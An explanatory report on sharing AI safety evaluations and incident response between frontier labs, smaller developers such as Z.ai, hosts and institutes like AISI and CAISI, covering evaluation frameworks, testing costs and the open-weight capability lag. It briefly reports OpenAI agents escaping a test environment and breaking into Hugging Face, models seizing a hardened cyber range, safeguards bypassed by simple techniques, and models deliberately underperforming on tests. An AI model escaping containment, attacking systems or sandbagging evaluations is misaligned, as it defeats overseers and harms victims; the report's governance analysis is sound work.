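# Sharing Safety Evaluation and Incident Response Among Large and Small AI Developers

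## What has to be shared out, and among whom?

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Incident response is the work of dealing with harmful events that involve an AI system, from preparing for them to repairing the damage. Both take money, skilled staff, secure computers and access to the model. A few large developers and government institutes have most of these resources, but smaller companies build and host models not far behind the best. Somebody therefore has to decide who does which part of the work, and what a small developer can reasonably leave to others.

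The question is only a few years old. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States set up a counterpart inside its standards agency, NIST, which now goes by the name of Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their most capable models for severe risks and to set out in advance which risks they would not accept. Google and Microsoft signed, and so did Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up now better known as Z.ai, on the same terms. Then, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models, as Cybernews recounts in *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

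### Designing, running and judging a test

Several organisations can share the work of an evaluation. The designer picks a potential harm, builds tasks that stand in for it and decides how to score them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that require ten or more years in the field. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

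Whoever runs the test needs the hardware, the model in a suitable form, and some skill at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The wording of a prompt can change a score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics results were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that Z.ai publishes its trained parameters, so CAISI could download it and run it on its own cloud servers. For the closed American models in the comparison, CAISI measured capabilities on versions with the system-level safeguards switched off. The public cannot get those versions, so an evaluator needs the developer's help.

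Judging means working out what a score implies outside the laboratory. A test that AISI reported in December 2026 shows how several organisations can split the work. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run. AISI cautioned that the network had no human defenders, the models had no safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them a better start than intended. The NCSC told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but added that the test did not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The median run by the faster model cost $168. If that is typical, computing time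 costs little compared with the expert labour of building such a network and interpreting the results, and many developers could share that labour.

Whether to release the model is a further judgement, and in practice the developer makes it.

### Responding to an incident

Incident response breaks down into six tasks, each with its own requirements.

| Task | What people have to do | What they need for it |
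|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Decide who is on call, which logs to keep and whom to warn | Staff time, and contacts at other organisations |
| Detecting | Notice that a model, or someone using it, is doing harm | Sight of the model's traffic or of the affected system |
| Containing | Stop the model, close an account, isolate a network | Control over the model or over the system under attack |
| Investigating | Reconstruct what happened and why | Logs from all sides, and people who know the model |
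| Reporting | Tell victims, authorities and other developers | A known recipient, and freedom to share the facts |
| Repairing | Fix the faulty safeguard or software and restore damaged systems | Access to the part that failed |

One company seldom has everything in the right-hand column. The developer of a closed model can monitor the model's traffic and cut off a user, but the victim holds the logs of its own network. The developer of an open-weight model loses most of its control on the day of release. As AISI points out, monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Containment then falls to whoever runs the copy. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, told Cybernews that businesses deploying a model must make sure their systems are secure. That is sensible advice for an honest business, but it does nothing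 about an attacker who runs the model on his own machines. In that case, only the victims and the authorities are left to respond.

### The actors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are large frontier developers. They train the most capable models and mostly sell access to them while keeping the weights private. US state laws apply this term only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations. Smaller developers have far less revenue, staff or compute, regardless of how capable their models are. Z.ai is the clearest example.

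Downstream developers modify or build on someone else's model, and they can be much bigger than the company that made it. Cybernews reports that SAP, the German software group, recently replaced some expensive models in its products with cheaper open-weight ones. SAP's revenue is many times that of the model developer Z.ai. Model hosts store or run other people's models. Hugging Face offers weights for download, while firms such as Fireworks and Together run the models and sell access. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 served by Fireworks and Together.

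Third-party evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. National bodies such as AISI and CAISI do similar work with public money and sometimes have access to classified knowledge. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes the aim as working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are widely used.

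The timing is often different with smaller foreign developers. CAISI dated its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, and Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Z.ai announced that it would delay the weights of the successor, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to complete safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 between its launch on 16 July 2026 and the planned publication of its weights by 27 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the latest frontier models.

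These roles overlap. Anthropic, a developer, acted as an evaluator when it tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this test, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic has the skills for this work, but it also has a commercial interest in the failings of a cheaper rival, so a reader would want someone neutral to repeat the test.

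### What "small" means

People call a developer small based on its revenue, its staff or the computing power it uses in training. These measures don't correlate very well with each other or with what the developer's models can do.

Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion, more than 600 times as much, though the first figure is a year's sales and the second is a run rate from the following summer. The paper also says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic this revenue. Despite its much lower revenue, Z.ai could presumably raise the money for a serious testing programme if it chose to, since investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026.

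Training compute is no better a measure, because a threshold at 10^26 operations would separate two models that are best treated as equal in ability. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, about 86 times as many, though Epoch marks that estimate as speculative. The error bars on the two scores overlap almost completely. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later, and better methods may explain part of why it needed less compute.

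Headcount may be the worst guide to how much safety work a developer can do. Amazon employs over a million people, most of whom don't work on AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Amazon's Ergo almost twice as many days behind the proprietary frontier as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in a comparison from 3 December 2026. The useful number for safety work would be how many people can build a test and interpret it, but companies rarely publish that.

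### How far behind are the open models?

Many smaller developers publish their weights, so outsiders can measure how quickly they catch up. Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for smaller developers' models, because OpenAI and Google have also released some and a small company can keep a good model closed. Still, Chinese firms such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have recently made the strongest open models.

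In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

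AISI measured cyber skills only. In July 2026 it compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks. On the range called The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. It did worse on the range, where it fell below a model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. The headline gap of "4 to 7 months" therefore somewhat understates DeepSeek's lag. However, AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models.

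Other estimates use different measures. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on its own set of benchmarks and published the result on 1 May. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score from a private firm, and warned that a short lag can hide a sizeable gap in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from a few months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. Epoch's newest cyber estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

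| Date (2026) | Source | Open-weight model | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's general benchmarks | about 8 months |
| 29 May | Epoch AI | Best available each day | ECI | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| 17 June | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's general and cyber benchmarks | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
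| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| 16 October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days; 177 days |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, notes that CAISI's mix includes a private benchmark, PortBench, and that such choices have a huge effect on the overall score. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 came within 6 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but trailed it by 36 on PortBench, which no developer could have practised on. Epoch acknowledges the same pattern and suspects that open-model developers tune harder for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate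 the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects also criticises both CAISI and Epoch for running models without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

Even within cybersecurity, the answer depends on the skill. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by eWeek, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into working exploits (54.4% against 78.0%).

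It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI found a shorter cyber lag in July than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but *Open-weight models* shows Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rising from three months in October 2025 to four in May. AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic believe that one open model, GLM-5.3, now has, and compare it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

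AISI treats the lag as time for network defenders to prepare. Smaller developers face the same deadline. If one of them waits until a large laboratory finds a dangerous ability before designing its own test for it, it has between three and eight months by these estimates, and perhaps longer if the private benchmarks are the better guide.

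## Who should design, run and judge which evaluations?

Researchers have proposed two main frameworks for deciding who should test AI models for serious risks. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared inspection regimes in other industries and drew a rule for AI from them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, adapted that rule to the narrower question of who should design the tests. The two papers largely agree, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because Merlin Stein, Robert Trager and Amin Oueslati worked on both.

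### How other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues use "audit" broadly, to include evaluations, inspections and monitoring. They divide every audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For an AI evaluation, these stages are designing the test, running it and judging the results.

They also distinguish four types of auditor. A company's own staff know the product and can see everything, but they serve the company's interests. An outside firm that the company selects has specialists and can start quickly, but it may go easy on a client whose repeat business it wants. If a public authority appoints the firm instead, the firm wins its next contract by doing good work, but tendering is slow. A public body is open to public scrutiny and can obtain security clearances and legal powers of access, but it is inflexible and tends to build expertise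 only when the public worries about a risk. These are ideal types, and they point out that in practice many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also work as consultants.

The comparison covers nine regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. It rates each industry as low, medium or high on up to seven factors. It groups four of these under the term "criticality": how badly outsiders could suffer, how poorly people understand the risk, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are how concentrated the market is, how rare the necessary skills are, and how much public attention the industry gets.

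| Regime | Average rating (1 = low, 3 = high) | Stages in which the regulator takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.43 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two of the three |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Developing standards |
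| Ratings of financial securities | 1.50 | Developing standards |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing standards |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing standards |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | Unsettled in 2024 |

Regulators do more of the work themselves where the ratings are higher. At nuclear plants, public inspectors collect evidence alongside the plant's own staff and then judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors, because there are too many kinds of device for a regulator to examine each one.

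But some of the ratings are shaky. The paper measured public attention by counting Google News results, and got 43 million for "cyber security nuclear plant" but about 50,000 for "cybersecurity power grid". That gap surely reflects the search terms more than what people worry about. The paper also gives sensitive information as one of the main reasons to involve public bodies in AI testing, but its own ratings don't fit that pattern well. Its appendix rates information sensitivity as low for medical software, which the regulator examines itself, and high for radio devices, which private auditors handle. The paper acknowledges that it describes how the regimes are organised and does not measure how well they work.

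### The split proposed for AI

Stein and colleagues first ask how critical an audit is. They argue that a public body, or a firm it appoints, should run critical audits. If people understand the risks well and the procedure is standard, efficiency matters more, so they consider the number of audits and who already has the staff, skills and access, or could get them cheaply. They then pick the type of auditor whose strengths suit the audit.

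Who should evaluate an AI model depends largely on the access the test requires. In a black-box test, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box test, the evaluator can also analyse its internal workings. Grey-box tests fall in between. Under one proposal, public bodies would take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, that require grey-box or white-box access, and that involve sensitive information. Officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer could work on these tests as one team.

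Standard benchmarks need only black-box access, so private firms can run them under public supervision. Under the proposal, private firms would also conduct most audits of a company's security against theft and intrusion, as well as governance audits, which examine, for example, whether a company has a process for identifying risks and a plan for emergencies. The public body would accredit the firms and penalise them for poor work. The proposal makes an exception for some security audits, and this exception could be large because a list of the weak points in a leading laboratory's defences would be worth stealing.

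Some evaluations take far more work than others. The authors asked 11 specialists how many people it would take to test one model if the risks were high. The specialists estimated that automated benchmarks would need one to three people for a week, and that expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, would need 10 to 100 people for a month. The authors would largely leave the most laborious tests to public bodies, which is why they think a country like the United States might need hundreds of public auditors.

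A 2024 comparison of AI with other industries leaves open whether AI is as critical as nuclear power. Depending on the assumptions, its average rating for AI ranges from slightly below the power grid to above nuclear cybersecurity. At the low end, its reasoning would leave most testing to private firms. The case for public testing therefore depends on a judgement about how dangerous AI is, which a comparison of other industries cannot provide. For cyber tests, at least, the higher ratings look more plausible now that OpenAI's models have taken over AISI's hardened practice network.

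The authors expect the split between public and private auditing to shift over time. In aviation, medical devices and several other fields, regulators learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. If private firms did everything from the start, the public body might never learn enough to supervise them. Those with the best access don't always share what they know. The paper's examples are oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors in the Enron scandal. Public bodies should therefore have a right to information from auditors as well as from companies.

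### Four ways to develop a test

Thurnherr and colleagues concentrate on developing evaluations. Someone has to work out how a model could contribute to a harm, turn this into something a test can measure, assemble the tasks, find a way to elicit the model's full ability and set the scoring criteria. They describe four arrangements for this work.

A national body can design, run and judge an evaluation itself. This protects classified information and keeps the test independent of AI companies, but it is expensive and does nothing to build up other evaluators. A national body can also hire outside experts and develop a test jointly with them, which brings in specialised knowledge but requires some coordination. AISI's work with SpecterOps on its practice network seems close to this joint approach.

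Alternatively, a public body, a foundation or an AI company can fund third parties to develop tests independently. Several groups can then try experimental methods and replicate each other's results, though the funder has less control over quality. Finally, AI companies can develop the tests, voluntarily or because the law requires it. They have extensive expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have an obvious interest in tests that make their models look safe.

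National bodies are independent, but leaving all evaluation to them raises a concern about public spending cuts. If only one institute can develop serious tests and it loses its budget, nobody else can take over.

### Capable first, then suitable

Thurnherr and colleagues choose between these arrangements using eight numbered criteria, four about the risk and four about the method, although their summary gives the total as nine.

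The first criterion about the risk is subject knowledge, since even a simple set of questions may require someone who knows virology very well. The second is secrecy. Some tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks draw on classified data, which private organisations can rarely work with on a large scale. The need for secrecy should not be exaggerated, however, because many biological tests can measure harmless skills, such as how well a model helps to troubleshoot a laboratory method. The third is urgency. If harm could come soon and no good test exists, whoever can develop one fastest should do so. The last is incentives. The more important it is to prevent a harm, the more the people who design the test should want to prevent it, and the larger the government's role should be if companies and third parties have other interests.

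The authors consider how much model access, money and technical skill an evaluation method requires, and whether an outsider could verify that it works. Some tests work on any model, so their designers need no special access. Others require many rounds of adjustment to one particular model. Designers also need deeper access if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the test has to account for people fine-tuning the model (training it further) for harmful purposes. The authors think it may be wise to test some closed models in the same way, in case the weights leak. Good documentation, established standards and replication by other researchers make a test easier to verify.

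The authors first use the criteria to work out who can develop a test at all. They then look for the most suitable candidate by asking who would develop an effective test fastest or most efficiently, and who is independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how long that would take.

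### Three worked examples

The authors apply this procedure to three tests. The table gives their ratings and answers.

| | Detailed bioweapon instructions, deep access | Human-uplift study, unclassified information | Black-box cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the skills | High | High | Medium |
| Sensitivity of the information | Classified | Low | Medium |
| Access to the model | Extensive | None needed | None needed |
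| Potential harm to outsiders | High | High | High |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Medium | High | High |
| Standardisation | Low | Medium | Low |
| Who should develop the test | National bodies | Funded third parties, possibly also companies | Funded third parties, possibly also companies |

In the bioweapon example, the evaluation tests whether a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon if someone tried hard to get them. Its designers need close to full access to the model and may need classified data on dangerous organisms. Few companies or independent evaluators could meet these requirements. A national body can consult government weapons experts without letting secrets out, and it has the independence that such a severe risk calls for. The paper concludes that national bodies should develop the test in-house.

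A human-uplift study compares how well people do a task with a model's help and without it. One example concerns unclassified knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. This study requires good biologists, but they don't need a security clearance or access to the model's internals, so groups outside government can design it. Nobody fully understands the many ways a model could contribute to such a weapon, and few people are good at designing tests for them. One recommendation is therefore for public bodies to fund several third parties to develop tests. Those bodies might also require AI companies to develop some tests, provided that others can verify them.

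Plenty of security experts inside and outside government could design black-box cyber tests. Most of the necessary information isn't classified, and the designers need only the model's inputs and outputs. The answer is therefore the same as for the uplift study.

The potential harm is high in all three examples, so it cannot explain why the answers differ. The bioweapon test goes to government because it involves classified information and needs deep access, both of which concern who is capable of doing the work. Judgements about who is suitable make little difference in these examples. The examples also rely on uncertainty about the risk, a factor from Stein and colleagues that is not among the eight numbered criteria and may be the missing ninth.

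The ratings are open to dispute. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that an uplift study would be fairly cheap to develop because it needs no long technical process. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year of testing, reports that human studies take a lot of time and very careful design, and that evaluators cannot cover every risk with them. If so, cost would rule out many of the smaller third parties that Thurnherr and colleagues hope to fund.

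The cyber example is also out of date. A black-box test of the public version of a closed model may measure how often the model refuses rather than what it could do, and CAISI got around this only with the developers' help. A cyber test meant to find the limit of a model's ability now looks more like a grey-box test, and by the paper's own criteria this strengthens the case for public involvement.

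### Where a developer's size comes in

Both frameworks sort organisations by type, so Google and a start-up with fifty employees both count as AI companies. But the strengths they attribute to companies are those of large ones. Stein and colleagues describe internal auditors as directly available, and Thurnherr and colleagues credit companies with high levels of expertise, whereas a small developer may have no virologist and no staff to spare for evaluations.

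In Stein and colleagues' framework, a developer's size matters only because it affects the structure of the market. They estimated the AI industry's concentration by assuming six firms, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each. With so few firms, a public body could examine every important model itself. Stein and colleagues recognised that new developers would increase the workload, and they recommended more public staff, a pool of accredited experts on call and more use of private auditors. By their reasoning, public bodies should run critical tests and private firms should run numerous ones, which leaves unclear who should run tests that are both. AI testing could easily be both, now that several smaller companies release models a few months behind the best.

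Their nine regimes also depend on the law, and their analysis covers only audits within a single jurisdiction. An aircraft maker has to satisfy the regulator in the country where it wants to sell, but a developer that publishes its weights abroad doesn't need permission from AISI or CAISI. The two institutes can still test the model, though they may judge it only after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

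Thurnherr and colleagues' question about who is capable covers money and skills, so it could take account of a developer's size. A small developer without the necessary biologists would not count as capable of designing the test, and someone else would have to do it. The paper does not discuss whether the developer should hold back its model in the meantime. It does separate paying for evaluations from carrying them out, and the authors think one can argue that AI companies should bear most of the cost because they gain the most from advanced models, even where their conflict of interest makes them the wrong people to do the work.

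One option in the paper is to require each company to spend a fixed share of its budget or computing power on the science of evaluation. The amount would adjust to the company's size, but perhaps too much. One per cent of revenue would have been about $1 million for Z.ai in 2025, compared with $650 million a year for Anthropic at its rate of sales in the summer of 2026. Yet both companies need to test their models for much the same dangers, and a bioweapons test costs a small developer as much as a large one. Tests that work on any model are a better solution, because one organisation can pay to design them and many developers can use them.

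Open weights also change the criterion of access. Before release, an outside evaluator depends on the developer for access, whether the developer is small or large. After release, every evaluator has full access without having to negotiate for it, though the bioweapon test might still have to stay in government because it requires classified information and rare skills.

### Expertise and conflicts of interest

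The people who know a model best usually work for the company that sells it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, has noted that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It also said that pressure to open internal evaluations to outside scrutiny may make a company examine itself less rigorously. Third-party evaluators are not automatically neutral either, since those that depend on contracts from the companies they test have a reason to keep them happy.

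Thurnherr and colleagues would let a company develop tests of its own models as long as a public body could verify that the tests work. This is sensible but hard to apply where it matters most. They say that established standards make a test easier to verify, yet they rate standardisation as low for black-box cyber tests, which are among those they might require companies to develop. Until better standards exist, a public body would need so much expertise to check such a test that it could probably design one itself.

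Even a well-designed capability test can give a misleading result, because people can prompt or train a model to hide an ability or reach a chosen score. Someone who checked only the test's design would miss this. To catch it, an outsider would have to run the test on the model the company means to release, and also look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

The paper's other main proposal is for public bodies to act as brokers. A national body could negotiate with a developer to get a third-party evaluator enough access. The evaluator would then depend less on the developer's goodwill, and the national body would see the contract and could tell whether the work addressed the right risks. Brokering could also help smaller developers, which may not know which evaluators are good. However, the broker needs some influence over the developer. A national body has influence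 over companies that value good relations with the government, but probably much less over a start-up on another continent.

The paper also proposes that companies report their evaluations to public bodies, publish a less detailed version, and register internal safety tests in advance. Registration would make it harder to quietly drop a test when the results are bad. Public bodies could bring more evaluators into the field by accrediting them and temporarily taking on some of their legal liability. The paper suggests that such support would be useful for two to four years, after which governments could focus on supervising a market that pays for itself.

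### Can one organisation design a test and another run it?

Any division of labour between designers, testers and judges depends on separating the stages of an evaluation, and Thurnherr and colleagues admit that the boundaries between those stages are blurry. A person who interprets a score may need to know the test's design in detail. When elicitation involves adjusting prompts and tools to one model over many rounds, the designer needs about as much access as the person who runs the test.

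The AI Security Institute's practice suggests that part of an evaluation can be designed separately from running it. In its first year, the institute faced tight deadlines before releases, so it prepared as much as possible before receiving a model. Staff wrote down the background, tasks, scoring and planned analysis, and drafted the report of the results. They left open the final prompts and technical settings, which they could work out only once they had the model. They also kept the tasks they used for elicitation separate from those in the test, because practising on the test questions would have inflated the score.

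The tests were harder to run well without the developer. The institute wanted versions of the model without the usual refusals, regular conversations with the company's technical staff, and the company's own results for comparison, but it did not want to reveal its full testing method. In such an arrangement, each side needs some of the other's knowledge to judge the result, because the company knows best how to get a strong performance out of the model and the institute knows best what a strong performance would mean for national security.

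Open-weight models make it easier for one group to design an evaluation and another to run it. Stein and colleagues advise evaluators to develop their methods on open models and transfer them to closed ones. A university group could design a test without asking any company for access, and a developer or national body could later run it on an unreleased model. Whoever runs the test would still have to do some elicitation on the unreleased model.

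Organisations can also divide the work by depth of testing. The AI Security Institute described three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual elicitation and new ways of attacking the model. The most serious cases get several weeks of expert red-teaming and possibly an uplift study. A less experienced organisation could run the automated tests, while the scarce experts concentrate on the models that need them. This depends on whether the automated tests catch everything important, which the institute called an open scientific question. It warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

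### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about responsibility, which provides evidence of the wider field's views that neither framework offers. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer over several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

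The experts considered 24 risks and seven types of actor, including developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised systems, users, and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). For each risk they knew something about, the experts rated each actor's responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The researchers declared a consensus only if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

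The experts gave general-purpose developers a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and reached consensus on this for most of them. Governance actors also received 4 or 5 for most risks, while members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. Several experts argued that developers should act because they make the design choices that later harms depend on. One thought governments bore more responsibility than companies because protecting the public is ultimately their job.

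The experts in the study also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new safety measures, they gave dangerous AI capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing one within five years, and weapons and cyberattacks 21%. With practical, affordable measures, both estimates fell to 12%. Even a fraction of these figures would justify treating the relevant tests as critical in Stein and colleagues' sense. The panel may be unusually worried, though, because its members study AI risks and many volunteered. The authors also note that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do.

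Saeri and colleagues warn that if responsibility is spread widely, everyone may wait for someone else to act. They also fear that developers and governments could fail together. A company that spends time on safety may fall behind its competitors, which gives it a reason to press for weaker rules. They conclude that developers and governments should keep the primary responsibility, while others add further layers of protection.

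This supports a strong role for both groups but gives little guidance on how to split the testing between them. The experts rated responsibility for addressing a risk, and a company can have that responsibility without being the right judge of its own model. The survey also didn't separate large developers from small ones. It defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and a large laboratory usually has all three. A small company that publishes a powerful model may contribute as much to a harm as a large one would, with far less ability to prevent it. A median of 4 or 5 for "general-purpose developers" doesn't show how the experts would have rated such a company.

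## What do smaller developers lack, and must they build it themselves?

A small developer has full access to its own model, which outside evaluators often struggle to get. It is more likely to lack specialists in biology or cybersecurity, people who have run a serious evaluation before, and money for long tests. It could buy or borrow some of these. Whether it should depends on what each one costs and whether other developers could use the same thing.

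### What testing costs

Almost any company can afford standard benchmarks. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of HELM, a broad collection of tests from Stanford University. Running it on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in access fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for open ones. Anthropic and Microsoft provided free access to their models. At $2 per chip-hour, the total would be about $78,000, or $2,600 per model.

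Models have since become more expensive to test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated the cost of running models on three public benchmarks, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and wrote much more text while working out an answer. A single run of SWE-Bench Verified, the set of programming problems, cost thousands of dollars for some models.

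Developers that trail the leaders benefit as the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls. At that rate, a company six months behind would pay roughly a third to a half of what the leaders paid to run the same benchmark with the same performance. The estimate is rough, and for SWE-Bench Verified the data are so limited that they are consistent with no fall in price.

None of the three benchmarks tests for a dangerous capability, either. Gundlach and colleagues also left out newer tests in which a model works through a long task with software tools, and they think these are becoming too expensive for independent researchers. Many cyber tests are of this kind. But a typical run on AISI's hardened practice network cost $168, which a small developer could easily pay.

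People cost far more. Stein and colleagues' specialists had in mind a month of expert red-teaming by 10 to 100 people, which would cost between $200,000 and $2 million at an assumed $20,000 per person. A small company could hire a virologist part-time, but few virologists also know how to test an AI model.

### Safety staff and published results

Even the large laboratories may have fewer safety staff than people assume. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked for the estimate after the four companies declined to give her figures, and reported it in a column carried by Mint.

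Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, so it probably missed some people. But it also used a broad definition, which included participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, though none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety work was part of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 people materially understated how many of its staff work daily on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply. The objection is reasonable, since an engineer who builds a filter against misuse may have a job title that doesn't mention safety. The companies could resolve the disagreement by publishing their own counts.

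A developer with fifty employees and the same share of safety staff would have fewer than two people to cover biology, cybersecurity, testing and incidents. This is an extrapolation, because Glass.ai did not count staff at any smaller developer.

Published test results are another possible measure of the gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. It found that developers' reporting on social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental harm was sparse and often superficial, while outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or were required by law. That reason would apply especially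 to a company with little money, though the study breaks down its results by region, sector and openness, not by developer size.

Reuel and colleagues also deliberately left out evaluations in areas such as biosecurity, so their results can't show how many smaller developers test for dangerous capabilities, or how well. Z.ai published no cyber results of its own for GLM-5.2, but it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work. One company's record isn't enough to generalise to Mistral, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Measuring the gap would require figures on staff, spending and tests from the smaller companies themselves.

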